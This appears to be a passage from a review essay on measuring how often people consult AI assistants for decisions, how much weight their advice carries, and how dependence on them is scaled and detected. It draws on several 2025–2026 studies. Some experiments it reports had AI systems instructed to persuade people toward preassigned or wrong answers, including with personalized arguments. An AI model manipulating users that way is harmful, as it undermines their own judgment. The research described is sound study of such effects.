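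The rate for one kind of choice may also not hold for others. Kim and colleagues interviewed a graduate student who handed over social dealings in the lab to a language model but stayed closely involved in coming up with research ideas. A study of those social dealings would give a much higher rate than a study of the student's research.

### What happens when asking takes effort

An experiment can give people a known number of choices and real opportunities to ask for advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people played a game as part of a university course assignment. Each player acted as a city manager and forecast figures such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In every round, the player made a first forecast, had a chance to get advice and then made a final forecast. Players were scored on accuracy.

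In ten of the rounds, players saw a recommendation from the city's own AI system. To see a second one, from a "personal AI", they had to type a code. The codes grew from four characters to six, eight and then ten. Players had ten seconds to type each code, except in the last two rounds, when they had eight seconds to type ten characters. Liu and Sinchaisri counted a consultation only if the player typed the code in time and the advice appeared.

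Players consulted the personal AI in 50.7% of rounds with four-character codes, 43.5% with six, 39.9% with eight and 24.6% with ten. Attempts to consult it fell much less, from 53.6% of rounds with four characters to 42.4% with ten, but the share of attempts that succeeded fell from nearly all to 58%. If the success rate had stayed the same, consultations would have fallen only to about 40%, so most of the drop came from players who wanted advice but failed to get it.

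The averages don't show the large differences between people. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained the advice in the ten rounds, and three obtained it in all ten. In the two rounds with four-character codes, 28 players consulted in neither, 12 in one and 29 in both. If everyone had had the same 50.7% chance of consulting in each round, about 34 players would have consulted in exactly one. Relatively few players therefore consulted at a rate close to the group average of around 50%.

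The experiment is weak evidence about effort itself. Everyone got the codes in the same order, so the longer codes also came later and with different forecasting tasks. Players may have grown bored, or decided from the results they saw after each round that the advice wasn't worth the typing. Liu and Sinchaisri had chosen the advised numbers beforehand, without a live AI. Making a forecast for an imaginary city is also very different from making a decision about a marriage.

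People would probably consult an assistant more if it were always at hand, on a phone or in an earpiece, if only because less effort would mean fewer failed attempts. But the experiment had no rounds in which players could choose to get the advice with a single tap. Even the shortest code, at four characters, took some effort, and players made no attempt in 46% of the rounds that used it. Some may have been happy with the free recommendation and others may have wanted to rely on themselves, so easier access might not change either group's choice.

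An assistant that is always available could also change the denominator. If asking takes two seconds, Ana may start to deliberate over things she used to do without thinking, such as which of two trains to catch. Her consultation rate would rise, though she would still do all the thinking she did before. If an assistant gives advice without waiting for a question, Ana could ask less, and her rate would fall while the assistant mediated more of her choices. A researcher studying such an assistant should record unrequested advice separately.

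The consultation rate also matters to other people who advise Ana, such as her brother, who knows what ChatGPT tends to say about job offers. Liu and Sinchaisri model an adviser who can predict what a personal AI will recommend but doesn't know whether the person will ask it. The adviser can adjust for the AI's influence if the person always asks, and doesn't need to if the person never does. The adviser does worst in between, when the same recommendation has to work whether or not the person asks. Given the influence the AI's advice had in the game, their formula puts the worst point at a consultation rate of about 58%.

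### How to measure the rate in daily life

No study published in 2026 appears to have measured a consultation rate for real choices across people's lives. Experience sampling could measure it by having people report each choice as it arises. In *Go with your gut! The beneficial mood effects of intuitive decisions*, 256 people did this for 14 days, reporting when they were about to make an everyday decision, and the researchers told them at random to go with their intuition or to analyze carefully. They reported 6,779 decisions, only about 1.9 per person per day, so people evidently report a small part of what they decide when they have to remember to do so. *Restoration in Its Natural Context* describes the main alternative, in which participants answer whenever they receive a signal.

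A study of consultation could use both kinds of report:

1. Define a choice as something the participant stopped to think about and has now settled, with at least two options. The salary and start date of one job belong to one choice.
2. Recruit about 500 adults from a panel that represents the population, including people who never use an assistant. Tell them that the study is about everyday decisions and don't mention AI.
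3. Send seven prompts a day for 14 days, at random waking times at least an hour apart. Each prompt asks which choices, if any, the participant settled in the past hour.
4. For each choice, ask how much it matters and then whom or what the participant consulted since it first came up. The list should include a partner, friends, colleagues, a search engine, an AI assistant and nobody.
5. Every evening, ask whether the participant settled any major decision that day, with the same follow-up questions.
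6. For each participant, divide the choices that involved an assistant by all the choices reported, first without weights and then with them.
7. Ask for permission to compare the answers with the participant's chat histories from every assistant they use.

The past hour is a good period to ask about. *SEMA3*, an article on software for such studies, explains that people answer questions about what they do "in general" from stable beliefs about themselves, but questions about the recent past from memories of particular events. Twice a day for a week, Pew Research Center has already asked members of a representative American panel how they had used their phones in the previous hour.

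Pew's 14 prompts would pick up only about nine of Ana's choices, even if she answered them all, so estimating one person's rate requires more prompts. In *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions*, participants received seven random prompts a day for 14 days and answered 82.8% of them. At that rate Ana would answer about 81 prompts, each covering one of her 224 waking hours. If every day were like the one described here, she would report about 51 choices, 15 of them with the assistant. Her estimated rate would be 30%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, which would distinguish her from someone who consults on 60% of choices but not from someone who consults on 40%. If she noticed only 1.9 choices a day, she would report about ten, and her true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

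The average for 500 people would be much more precise, to within about three points even if their rates varied widely. But the access experiment shows why the average shouldn't be reported alone. An average of 30% could mean that everyone consults an assistant on 30% of choices, or that 30% of people consult one on every choice and the rest never do.

The evening question is included for the weighted rate, because the prompts would cover only 36% of waking hours and would probably miss the hour in which Ana settled the job offer. Researchers could count each major decision from the evening reports once and multiply the number of small choices from the prompts by 2.8 to account for the hours not covered. To avoid double counting, they would have to remove from the prompt data any major decision also reported in the evening. People would still rate the importance of their choices after consulting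 the assistant, which may already have affected their ratings.

Even a few missed prompts could bias the results. Someone in a quarrel or a meeting is likely to ignore a phone and is probably also deciding things without an assistant, while someone typing to ChatGPT already has the phone in hand. If people answer more readily when they are using an assistant, the study will overstate the share of choices on which they consult one.

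The prompts may also change what they measure. After a few days, people may notice more of the small choices they make alone, which would lower the rate, or start to wonder whether they should have asked someone. The chat histories would show whether a participant's use of assistants changed when the prompts began. They would also include some of the one-line questions that people forget, though matching a message such as "blue or grey?" to a reported choice would take some guesswork.

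## How much weight the advice carries

Ana's consultation rate would be the same if she had ignored everything the assistant suggested. To find out how far advice moves people, psychologists ask for one judgment before the advice and another after it, and calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

For Ana's job offer, the weight is (60 − 40)/(80 − 40), or 0.5, so she moved halfway to the advice. A weight of 0 means that someone did not move, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted the advice in full. The weight can also fall outside that range. If Ana had moved away from the advice, to 30, it would have been −0.25.

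To calculate an influence-weighted share, we multiply each choice's stakes weight by its weight of advice, add up the results and divide by the total stakes. The job contributes 11 × 0.5, or 5.5 points. On each of the two small choices, Ana gave up her first leaning and followed the assistant, so the weight of advice is 1 and each contributes 1 point. The total is 7.5 out of 20, or 37.5%, compared with 65% if we count everything she asked about.

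The influence-weighted share also depends less on the arbitrary weight given to the job. As that weight rises from 1 to 100, the share rises from 25% to 48%, while the weighted consultation rate rises from 30% to 94%.

But Ana also talked to her brother about the job, and the formula attributes the whole change in her rating to the assistant. If the assistant moved her from 40 to 70 and her brother then moved her back to 60, the assistant's weight was 0.75. A researcher would need a rating after each conversation to separate the two effects.

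The weight also doesn't show whether a decision changed. If Ana takes any job she rates above 50, moving from 40 to 60 made her take this one. If she had moved from 10 to 45 on the same advice, the weight would still have been 0.5, but she would have turned the job down.

### Yes-or-no choices

When people choose between two options, researchers usually count answers instead of measuring distances. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) uses two common measures. The agreement fraction is the proportion of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the proportion of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

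The study's 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 predictions on one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They answered, saw predictions from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again.

With one adviser, the agreement fraction was 0.86 for income and 0.80 for reoffending, which makes the two groups look similar. The switch fractions were much further apart, at 0.54 and 0.33. These averages imply that in both tasks participants agreed with the AI about 70% of the time before seeing its advice, so someone who never read the advice would have had an agreement fraction of about 0.70.

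The switch fraction solves that problem by excluding cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, so it misses any reassurance the person got from the agreement. It also treats a change of mind as all or nothing. If we count a rating above 50 as a yes, Ana switched on all three choices she took to the assistant, so both of her fractions are 100%, even though she moved only halfway toward its advice on the most important one.

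Some people would have switched even without advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often they would from their confidence in their first answer. It assumes that someone who is certain would never switch by chance, and that someone with no idea would switch half the time. This baseline averaged 40% on the questions participants were least sure about, so a switch fraction of 0.5 on such questions would be weak evidence that the advice had any effect.

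The weight of one assistant's advice can also depend on what other assistants recommend. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants disagreed with a panel of three AIs about someone's income, they switched answers 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time if it was split. People who take one model's answer to another for a second opinion may respond similarly, in which case measuring each model's weight separately makes little sense.

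### The UK advice-following trial

Guessing a stranger's income is very different from deciding what to do about one's own marriage or career. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice that people could act on in their own lives. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In July 2025, the team recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population.

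Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, a widely used OpenAI model at the time. In eight versions, the model discussed a personal problem, and its instructions varied in whether they stressed safety, asked for specific, practical advice, and included personal information about the participant. In the ninth version, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

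Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had. So did 59.5% of the control group.

The control group's 59.5% makes the first number much less striking. GPT-4o gave this group advice about hobbies, at a rate of about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, so the figure doesn't estimate how many people would have acted without an AI. It does show that most people will report following a chatbot's advice even after a casual chat about something they enjoy. Someone who loves baking and is advised to try sourdough, for example, can easily say three weeks later that they did. We therefore can't conclude that three quarters of people acted differently because of GPT-4o.

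We also cannot subtract one figure from the other and treat the 16-percentage-point difference as the influence of the advice, because the two groups discussed different things and the conversations about personal problems contained more advice. Participants whose conversations were denser with advice were more likely to report following it, perhaps because more suggestions give a person more chances to follow one.

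The trial cannot yield a weight of advice, because Luettgau and colleagues asked beforehand about people's mood, health and circumstances but not about their plans. Someone who had decided to see a doctor before GPT-4o recommended it counts as having followed the advice. Earlier plans probably don't explain every case, since people were somewhat more likely to report following advice that had surprised them. Any of the reports could also be inaccurate, because nobody checked what participants did.

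The effect of personalization is easier to interpret. When GPT-4o had participants' personal information, 77.7% of them reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Both groups had discussed personal problems and answered the same question, so any tendency to exaggerate should have affected them about equally. The effect is small, plausibly anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a commercial assistant may remember hundreds of conversations, which could make the effect larger.

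To test whether people were more cautious when more was at stake, the study used a language model to rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. More than 60% of people who received high-stakes advice said they had followed it, and this share did not clearly decline as the stakes rose. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice.

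The evidence is too weak to support Luettgau and colleagues' inference that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the possible consequences. The researchers did not randomize the stakes, most of the conversations were about fairly minor matters, and people advised to make a big change may already have been ready for it. Still, the result matters for the influence-weighted share. If people followed only trivial advice, weighting by stakes would make an assistant's share much smaller, but the trial gives little reason to expect such a drop.

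People can also give advice a lot of weight without benefiting from it. At the follow-up, people who had discussed their problems were no better off on a combined measure of well-being than people who had discussed their hobbies.

### Trust and actual change

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that researchers can't infer how much weight people give an assistant's advice from how much they say they trust it.

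In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and there was no correct order. Participants then talked to an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had chosen in advance, and ranked the companies again. For half of the participants, the AI tied its arguments to their work, age, income or values. It used the same facts about the companies in both groups.

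With these personal arguments, 59.2% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% without them. The two groups gave the AI similar ratings for trustworthiness, intelligence, likeability and the correctness of its advice. But when asked how much the AI had influenced them, participants gave an average of 5.20 out of 7 with personal arguments and 4.46 without. Asking about influence therefore seems more useful than asking about trust, though neither can replace comparing people's judgments before and after the advice.

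Rahman and colleagues adapted the weight of advice to rankings. They measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company would have to move. If a participant starts with B, A, C and the AI argues for A, B, C, the distance is 2. The weight is the fraction of that distance the participant closes. Dividing the average movement by the average starting distance gives a rough weight of 0.37 without personal arguments and 0.56 with them.

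The result depends on the measure, though. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company, and those ratings moved towards the AI's ranking by almost the same amount in both groups (27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without). Personal arguments may have changed how people ordered companies they already considered about equally good, without making them much keener to invest.

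People who started further from the AI's ranking moved further towards it but were less inclined to think it was right. A researcher who relied on their opinion of the advice would have expected them to move less.

Jones and colleagues found a similar gap on questions with correct answers. Psychology students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The model was right in all of the first four conversations with some students and wrong in all four with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

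When students did not learn the correct answers, 90% of those with the reliable assistant adopted its fifth answer, as did 89% of those with the unreliable one. Yet the second group had some idea that their assistant was poor. On a seven-point scale of how often their assistant had said incorrect things, they gave it an average of 4.0, compared with 3.0 for the reliable assistant. In a separate experiment, where students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% of those with the reliable assistant adopted its fifth answer, compared with 61% of those with the unreliable one.

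Those percentages are so high partly because each student had been very unsure about the fifth question. A later experiment used the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The always-wrong assistant still persuaded 48% of students who got no feedback and 21% of those who got feedback.

This result is worrying for personal decisions, because feedback on them is usually late or missing. If Ana takes the job, she will never find out how the next year would have gone if she had stayed. But the students had little to lose by giving a wrong answer about physics, and might have been more careful with a decision of their own.

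### Five days of advice

The experiments so far measure the effect of a single session or a few short conversations on one occasion, but the weight people give to advice may change as they get used to an assistant. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, reports on 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot, including how to set boundaries and repair strained relationships, for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days.

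The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. The first had no information about them and no memory of earlier sessions, the second received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand. After each session, participants reported how ready they were to take the chatbot's advice.

On the first day, people who used either personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people who used the plain one. This seems to conflict with the UK trial and the investment experiment, in which personalization increased the effect of advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot they have just met appears to know them. That can't fully explain the result for the chatbot with a memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. It did have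 instructions to personalize its replies, and those may have put people off.

Willingness to take advice rose over the five days in all three groups, fastest among people whose chatbot had the survey profile. A weight measured on the first day could therefore be too low for a regular user. But every participant had a chatbot, and the sessions covered different topics, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the rise. Participants were also reporting their own willingness, and the other experiments show that such reports can be a poor guide to what people do.

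After the last session, participants did a task in which an AI suggested unusual uses for a household object. They believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. Akbulut and colleagues found no sign that personalization led people to accept more impossible suggestions. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, about half a suggestion more on average, but this finding was exploratory and needs to be replicated.

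### Confirmed leanings and missing options

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches the first judgment, because the formula then divides by zero. This happened with 35 of Rahman and colleagues' 240 participants (14.6%), who had chosen the AI's ranking before they saw it. Such matches are probably more common in everyday life, since people often consult an assistant about something they already want to do. A small difference between the advice and the first judgment can also inflate the weight. If Ana starts at 40, gets advice of 42 and ends at 50, the weight is 5.

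Suppose the assistant had agreed with Ana's first leaning on both small choices. If we count their weight as 0, her influence-weighted share falls from 37.5% to 5.5/20, or 27.5%. If we leave them out, it is 5.5/18, or 31%. Neither solution is satisfactory, because agreement can have consequences even when it doesn't change the person's judgment. Someone thinking of leaving a partner may hear from an assistant that this sounds reasonable, stop thinking about it that evening, and never call the friend who would have disagreed and might have changed their mind.

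Besides recording which option people choose, a researcher could ask them to rate their confidence before and after seeing the advice, which would capture some of the reassurance it gives. In Tsuchiya and Baba's dating task, average confidence rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a scale from 0 to 6 after people saw one AI's advice. The researcher could also ask whether people had intended to think longer or consult someone else, and whether they still did so after the assistant agreed with them.

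Influence is even harder to measure when an assistant determines which options a person considers. Suppose Ana had started by asking what she could do about the job offer, and the assistant had listed accepting it, declining it and asking for a later start date. It didn't mention using the offer to ask her current employer for a raise, and she never thought of that herself. She then chose among the three options on her own. The assistant recommended nothing, so there is no advice to put in the formula. Even if she later asked for a recommendation, her first recorded judgment would already reflect the list. A similar problem arises when people delegate value judgments to an assistant, which researchers have found in transcripts of real conversations, because the assistant can supply the standard by which they compare the options.

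The experiments described here avoid this issue by fixing the options. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study and students in Jones and colleagues' study had two possible answers, and Rahman and colleagues' investors had three companies to consider. To study the options themselves, a researcher could ask people to write down what they are considering before they open an assistant, and again when they decide. Comparing the two lists would show which options the assistant had added and which the person had dropped. Writing the first list might make people think of more options, so a comparison group should consult the assistant without writing the first list.

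### What would have happened without the assistant

All of these measures use the first judgment as a substitute for what the person would have decided without the assistant. It is often a bad substitute, because the person hadn't finished thinking. If Ana had slept on the job offer, she might have reached 60 on her own. The assistant would then have made no difference to her final rating, although the weight of its advice was 0.5. Or she might have called a former colleague who knew the company and who talked her down to 20. The assistant would then have made a difference of 40 points, twice the change in her ratings.

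We don't know what she would have decided without the assistant, or whom she would have asked. The second matters because an assistant's advice may replace a person's. After five days, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants whose chatbot was plain or had a memory had become less comfortable asking people, while those whose chatbot had the survey profile were as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The study had no group without a chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the drop in comfort the advice sessions caused.

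Researchers can learn something about the first unknown without taking the assistant away. Rahman and colleagues chose the AI's ranking without regard to what the participant thought. If participants had only reconsidered on their own, their new rankings would have been no closer to the AI's on average than their old ones. The new rankings were closer, so the AI must have influenced participants. But this method works only if the AI argues for positions that researchers have assigned to it, which would be indefensible when someone is making a decision about their real job or marriage.

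The more direct approach is to withhold the assistant at random. Participants would record each choice as it arises, along with their first leaning and how much the choice matters. An app would then toss a coin to determine whether they may use an assistant for that choice. After deciding, they would report what they chose, whom they consulted and how long they thought about it. Because access is assigned at random, any difference between the choices made with and without it, beyond random variation, must come from having access to the assistant.

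Suppose people abandon their first leaning on 40% of choices when the assistant is available and 25% when it isn't. Access to the assistant then changed the outcome of at least 15% of choices. The true figure could be higher, because the assistant might also have led some people to keep a leaning they would otherwise have abandoned, which would shrink the difference between the two rates. Similarly, if people consult another person on 30% of choices without the assistant and 20% with it, the assistant replaced human advice on at least 10%.

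This would produce good averages but poor estimates for individuals. If Ana recorded three suitable choices a day for two weeks, she would have about 21 of each kind, and her difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 28 points. With 500 people like her, the margin for the average would be a point or two. No experiment could show what she would have done about this job offer, because she can't decide on it both with and without the assistant. For rare and important choices, researchers can only compare groups of people.

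Withholding the assistant has other difficulties:

- **Postponement.** People may put off a decision until the assistant is available again, or use a different one. It would help to withhold all assistants for a week at a time instead of for one choice, although some decisions would still wait.
- **Habit.** Someone who has used an assistant every day for two years may have lost touch with the friends they used to ask, or be out of practice at deciding alone. A week without it shows what that person does now, which may differ from what they would have done if they had never started.
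- **Safety.** It would be wrong to cut off someone who is using an assistant to decide whether to go to hospital or leave a violent partner. Participants would need to be able to override the coin toss, and they would probably do so most often for the choices that matter most.

Researchers could deal with the overrides by comparing all the choices for which the coin toss allowed the assistant with all those for which it didn't, even when people ignored the result. This would keep the comparison fair but dilute the estimated effect, most of all for high-stakes choices. An influence-weighted share based on such a trial would therefore probably be too low.

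## Dependence and the scales that measure it

A week without an assistant would show how people cope as well as what they decide. None of the measures so far can detect whether someone depends on the assistant. Ana's consultation rate of 30% would be the same whether or not an outage upset her.

Dependence on an assistant can be instrumental, where people need its help to decide or to work, or emotional, where they need the relationship with it. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, distinguish both from reliance. Someone who has an assistant plan a holiday relies on it, but becomes dependent only if they come to need it for things they could once do alone. The paper's signs of emotional dependence include confiding private details and feeling less need to talk to people. These signs are less conclusive,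 because a person can prefer a chatbot's company and still be fine without it.

### The LLM-D12

*LLM-D12* (Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) presents a 12-item questionnaire with a separate subscale for each form of dependence. People rate statements about the language model they use most, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), with no neutral option. The score for each subscale is the sum of its six answers and ranges from 6 to 36.

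Nothing in Ana's day determines how she would answer, so the table uses invented answers for her. The averages come from 526 British users.

| Statement, in brief | Ana | British average |
|---|---|---|
| Less confident making decisions without it | 3 | 3.3 |
| Loses track of time using it | 2 | 3.4 |
| Finds tasks more rewarding with it | 4 | 4.0 |
| Turns to it even for decisions they could make alone | 5 | 3.8 |
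| It is their "go-to" for help with decisions | 4 | 3.9 |
| Somewhat uneasy making decisions without it | 2 | 2.8 |
| **Instrumental total** | **20** | **21.2** |
| Shares details of private life with it | 4 | 2.5 |
| Treats it as a genuine companion | 1 | 2.9 |
| Feels less alone when they need to talk | 1 | 2.4 |
| Finds socializing more engaging because of it | 1 | 2.0 |
| Uses it only as a tool (reversed) | 2 | 2.4 |
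| Feels less alone and has less need to talk to others | 1 | 2.1 |
| **Relationship total** | **10** | **14.3** |

The "only as a tool" statement counts in reverse. Ana agrees with it (5), so she scores 7 − 5, or 2.

Only two of the instrumental statements are about being without the model. Two others are about how readily people consult it, and they account for 9 of Ana's 20 points. The instrumental subscale therefore partly measures consultation, so it is a poor test of whether consultation and dependence are correlated. None of the six relationship statements is about losing the model, so a high total on them suggests a bond but doesn't show how much losing the model would hurt.

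To develop the scale, Yankouskaya and colleagues wrote 26 statements and used factor analysis, which looks for groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. They found two groups in one half of the sample and confirmed them in the other half. A model with two kinds of dependence fitted the answers much better than a model with one, although the two kinds were strongly correlated (about 0.7). Answers within each subscale were also consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha (which normally runs from 0 to 1) of 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale.

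The researchers dropped seven statements early on because agreement with them didn't rise steadily with people's other answers. All seven were reverse-worded, and several were about managing equally well without the model. Removing them made the scale more consistent, but people who tend to agree with whatever they read will now get higher scores. Some of the correlation between the two subscales could come from this tendency.

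How people used their model explained only 16% of the variation in instrumental scores and 19% in relationship scores. The usage questions covered frequency, device, location and whether people typed or spoke. Most participants were frequent users (the average was 8.5 on a scale from 0 to 10), so the association might be stronger in a sample with more occasional users. Even so, a usage log would probably be a poor substitute for asking people about dependence.

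Yankouskaya and colleagues argue that dependence isn't necessarily harmful, and they don't specify when a supportive companion becomes a problem. Ana's score of 20 is close to the British average, but that doesn't mean it's healthy.

The same two groups of statements also appeared in other languages. Tran and colleagues found them among 386 people in Spain, and *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* reports them among 402 German speakers. The Spanish study admitted only people who used a model almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so its scores cannot be used to estimate how common dependence is in Spain.

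In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) tested the scale on 387 people and had to drop the "only as a tool" statement. When 55 participants answered again a week later, their scores were satisfactorily stable. Dependence was unrelated to how much people enjoy effortful thinking. The researchers take this as a hint that people offload work strategically rather than to avoid thinking. This is weak evidence, because someone who loves hard problems can still come to need help with them.

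### Scales based on addiction and relationships

Most other questionnaires are based on criteria for addiction. Yu, Chen and Yang's Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (2024) has 11 items adapted from the criteria for internet gaming disorder in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. The items cover preoccupation, withdrawal, loss of control, conflict with the rest of life, use to change one's mood, and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect). One item is about becoming fully absorbed when using the chatbot.

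The four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI used this scale to measure problematic use. After the first week, the average score was 1.20, where 1 is the minimum. Fang and colleagues give the maximum as 4 in one place and 5 in others, but the average is very low either way. When nearly everyone scores close to the minimum, a scale can identify a few people in trouble but can't measure differences among the rest well.

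To measure emotional dependence in the trial, Fang and colleagues adapted the Affective Dependence Scale, which psychologists developed for relationships between people. The adapted version covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. The average score after a week was 1.45 out of 5. They analyzed the scores as averages and didn't sort participants into dependent and non-dependent groups.

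*Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted only the craving items from a scale of this kind. The study replaced references to a partner with references to AI and reworded items that still sounded romantic. Five experts rated the new items for relevance and clarity, and their agreement was high (0.96 out of 1). This shows that experts found the items suitable, but not that a teenager with a high score would suffer during an AI outage.

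Two questionnaires from 2025 are broader. The Generative AI Dependency Scale has 11 items on preoccupation with AI, harm to work or social life, and discomfort when access is limited. Its developers validated it in community samples by comparing scores with people's motives, behaviour and psychological traits. The 18-item LLMs Dependence Scale combines ideas about addiction with research on trust in computers. Its functional part covers tasks and decisions, and its "existential" part covers identity, companionship and managing emotions.

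Tran and colleagues judge these addiction-based scales acceptably reliable and note that higher scores are associated with lower well-being and less critical thinking. They object that most of the scales add different kinds of need into one total, so someone who can't write a report without ChatGPT might get the same score as someone who needs it to get through an evening.

For *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), Chen, Xue and colleagues interviewed 52 people in China who had emotional relationships with AI. Of these, 33 described reacting badly when the AI was unavailable or lost its memory of them. The researchers developed a questionnaire from the interviews and tested it on 673 Chinese users. The final version has 20 items, five each on feeling that the connection is real, anxiety about separation, confiding in the AI, and romantic intimacy.

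Average scores on its five-point scale rose from 2.23 among people who called their AI a tool or assistant to 4.17 among those who called it a friend, partner or family member. This is reassuring but unsurprising, because many of the items ask about the same relationship in different words. A more informative result is that scores correlated more strongly with the proportion of people's AI use that was emotional (0.44) than with daily time spent using AI (0.27), though both usage figures were self-reported. Chen and colleagues intend the scale to be neutral about whether a strong bond is good or bad, so a high score does not by itself indicate a problem.

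For measuring dependence, what matters most is whether a questionnaire covers being without the assistant:

| Questionnaire | Items | Coverage of being without it |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-D12, instrumental | 6 | Two items |
| LLM-D12, relationship | 6 | None |
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 | Withdrawal |
| Adapted Affective Dependence Scale | 9 | Distress at separation |
| Generative AI Dependency Scale | 11 | Discomfort when access is limited |
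| LLMs Dependence Scale | 18 | Discomfort when support is unavailable |
| Affective bonding scale | 20 | Five items on separation anxiety |

All of these scales rely on self-reports, and someone who has never gone more than an hour without an assistant can only guess how a week without one would feel.

### What young adults mean by dependence

People may also use the word "dependent" differently from the researchers who write the scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. They asked participants to define and describe AI dependence in their own words, rate how far they agreed that they were dependent, and answer items from several existing scales.

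Seventy-four participants (26%) agreed that they were dependent. Yet at least half of them disagreed with the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots", with a median answer of 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for everyone else. They also tended to disagree that they felt uneasy, anxious or upset when they couldn't use a chatbot. The median answer on emotional dependence was 1 out of 5 in both groups.

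They instead described using AI constantly for many purposes, wanting to save time, and handing over their thinking to it. One participant said AI was the first thing that came to mind when they had a question. Another felt they had to talk to a chatbot before making a decision. The choices ranged from where to eat to "work, health, and life decisions". Someone who knew a heavy user reported that this person had asked a chatbot to set their children's daily routine, including wake-up times and bedtimes.

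Many participants worried about losing abilities. A programmer noticed their coding skills fading as they reviewed more code and wrote less. Another participant knew they could learn new things alone but felt almost helpless without a chatbot. These accounts resemble instrumental dependence more than a craving for company. Only five of the 74 participants reported companionship-related reasons for using a chatbot.

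Milton and colleagues conclude that the existing scales don't match how young people experience dependence. That may be right, because scales modelled on addiction contain little about fading skills or the loss of confidence that comes with them. But some participants may have called themselves dependent only because they used AI a lot. If dependence means need, a scale could be working properly when it gives those people low scores. The phrase "too much" also adds a judgment that use is excessive, whereas many people need something, such as glasses, without thinking they use it too much.

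People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the others used them several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the groups, although Milton and colleagues counted only large differences. Frequency of use is closer to a consultation rate than session length is, so people rating their own dependence may partly be estimating how many of their choices go through a chatbot. The sample came from a paid-survey website and a newsletter for interns, so the 26% isn't an estimate for young Americans in general.

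### Looking for dependence in conversations

A company that runs an assistant can look for signs of dependence in what people write or say to it. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion study to the four-week trial, OpenAI researchers and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab analyzed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations without any person reading them.

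They used 25 automated classifiers, each of which is a language model with instructions to answer one question about a conversation with yes, no or unsure. The classifiers look for affective cues, meaning signs that emotion plays a part in the exchange. They work in two stages:

1. Five broad classifiers check the conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the model for emotional support.
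2. If a relevant broad classifier answers yes, narrower ones look for particular cues. There are 20 of these. Twelve examine the user's messages (for affection, say, or distress that the chatbot was unavailable), six examine the assistant's (for pet names, for example) and two examine exchanges between them.

Phang and colleagues then calculated the proportion of each user's conversations that triggered each classifier. A person with two conversations, one of them about loneliness, scores 50%, while someone with 50 such conversations out of 1,000 scores 5%.

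Longer conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, and one flagged message is enough to mark the whole conversation. A five-message conversation then has about a 5% chance of being wrongly marked, and a fifty-message one has about a 39% chance. To try to correct for this in the trial data, where the classifiers examined messages one at a time, Phang and colleagues calculated how likely a smaller random sample of the messages was to contain a flagged one. Heavier users still triggered the classifiers more often, but the scores of the heaviest users fell relative to the rest. For conversations outside the trial, the classifiers assessed each conversation as a whole.

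The study compared two groups who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. "Power users" had ranked among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the controls were a random sample of its users. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, sometimes more than twice as often.

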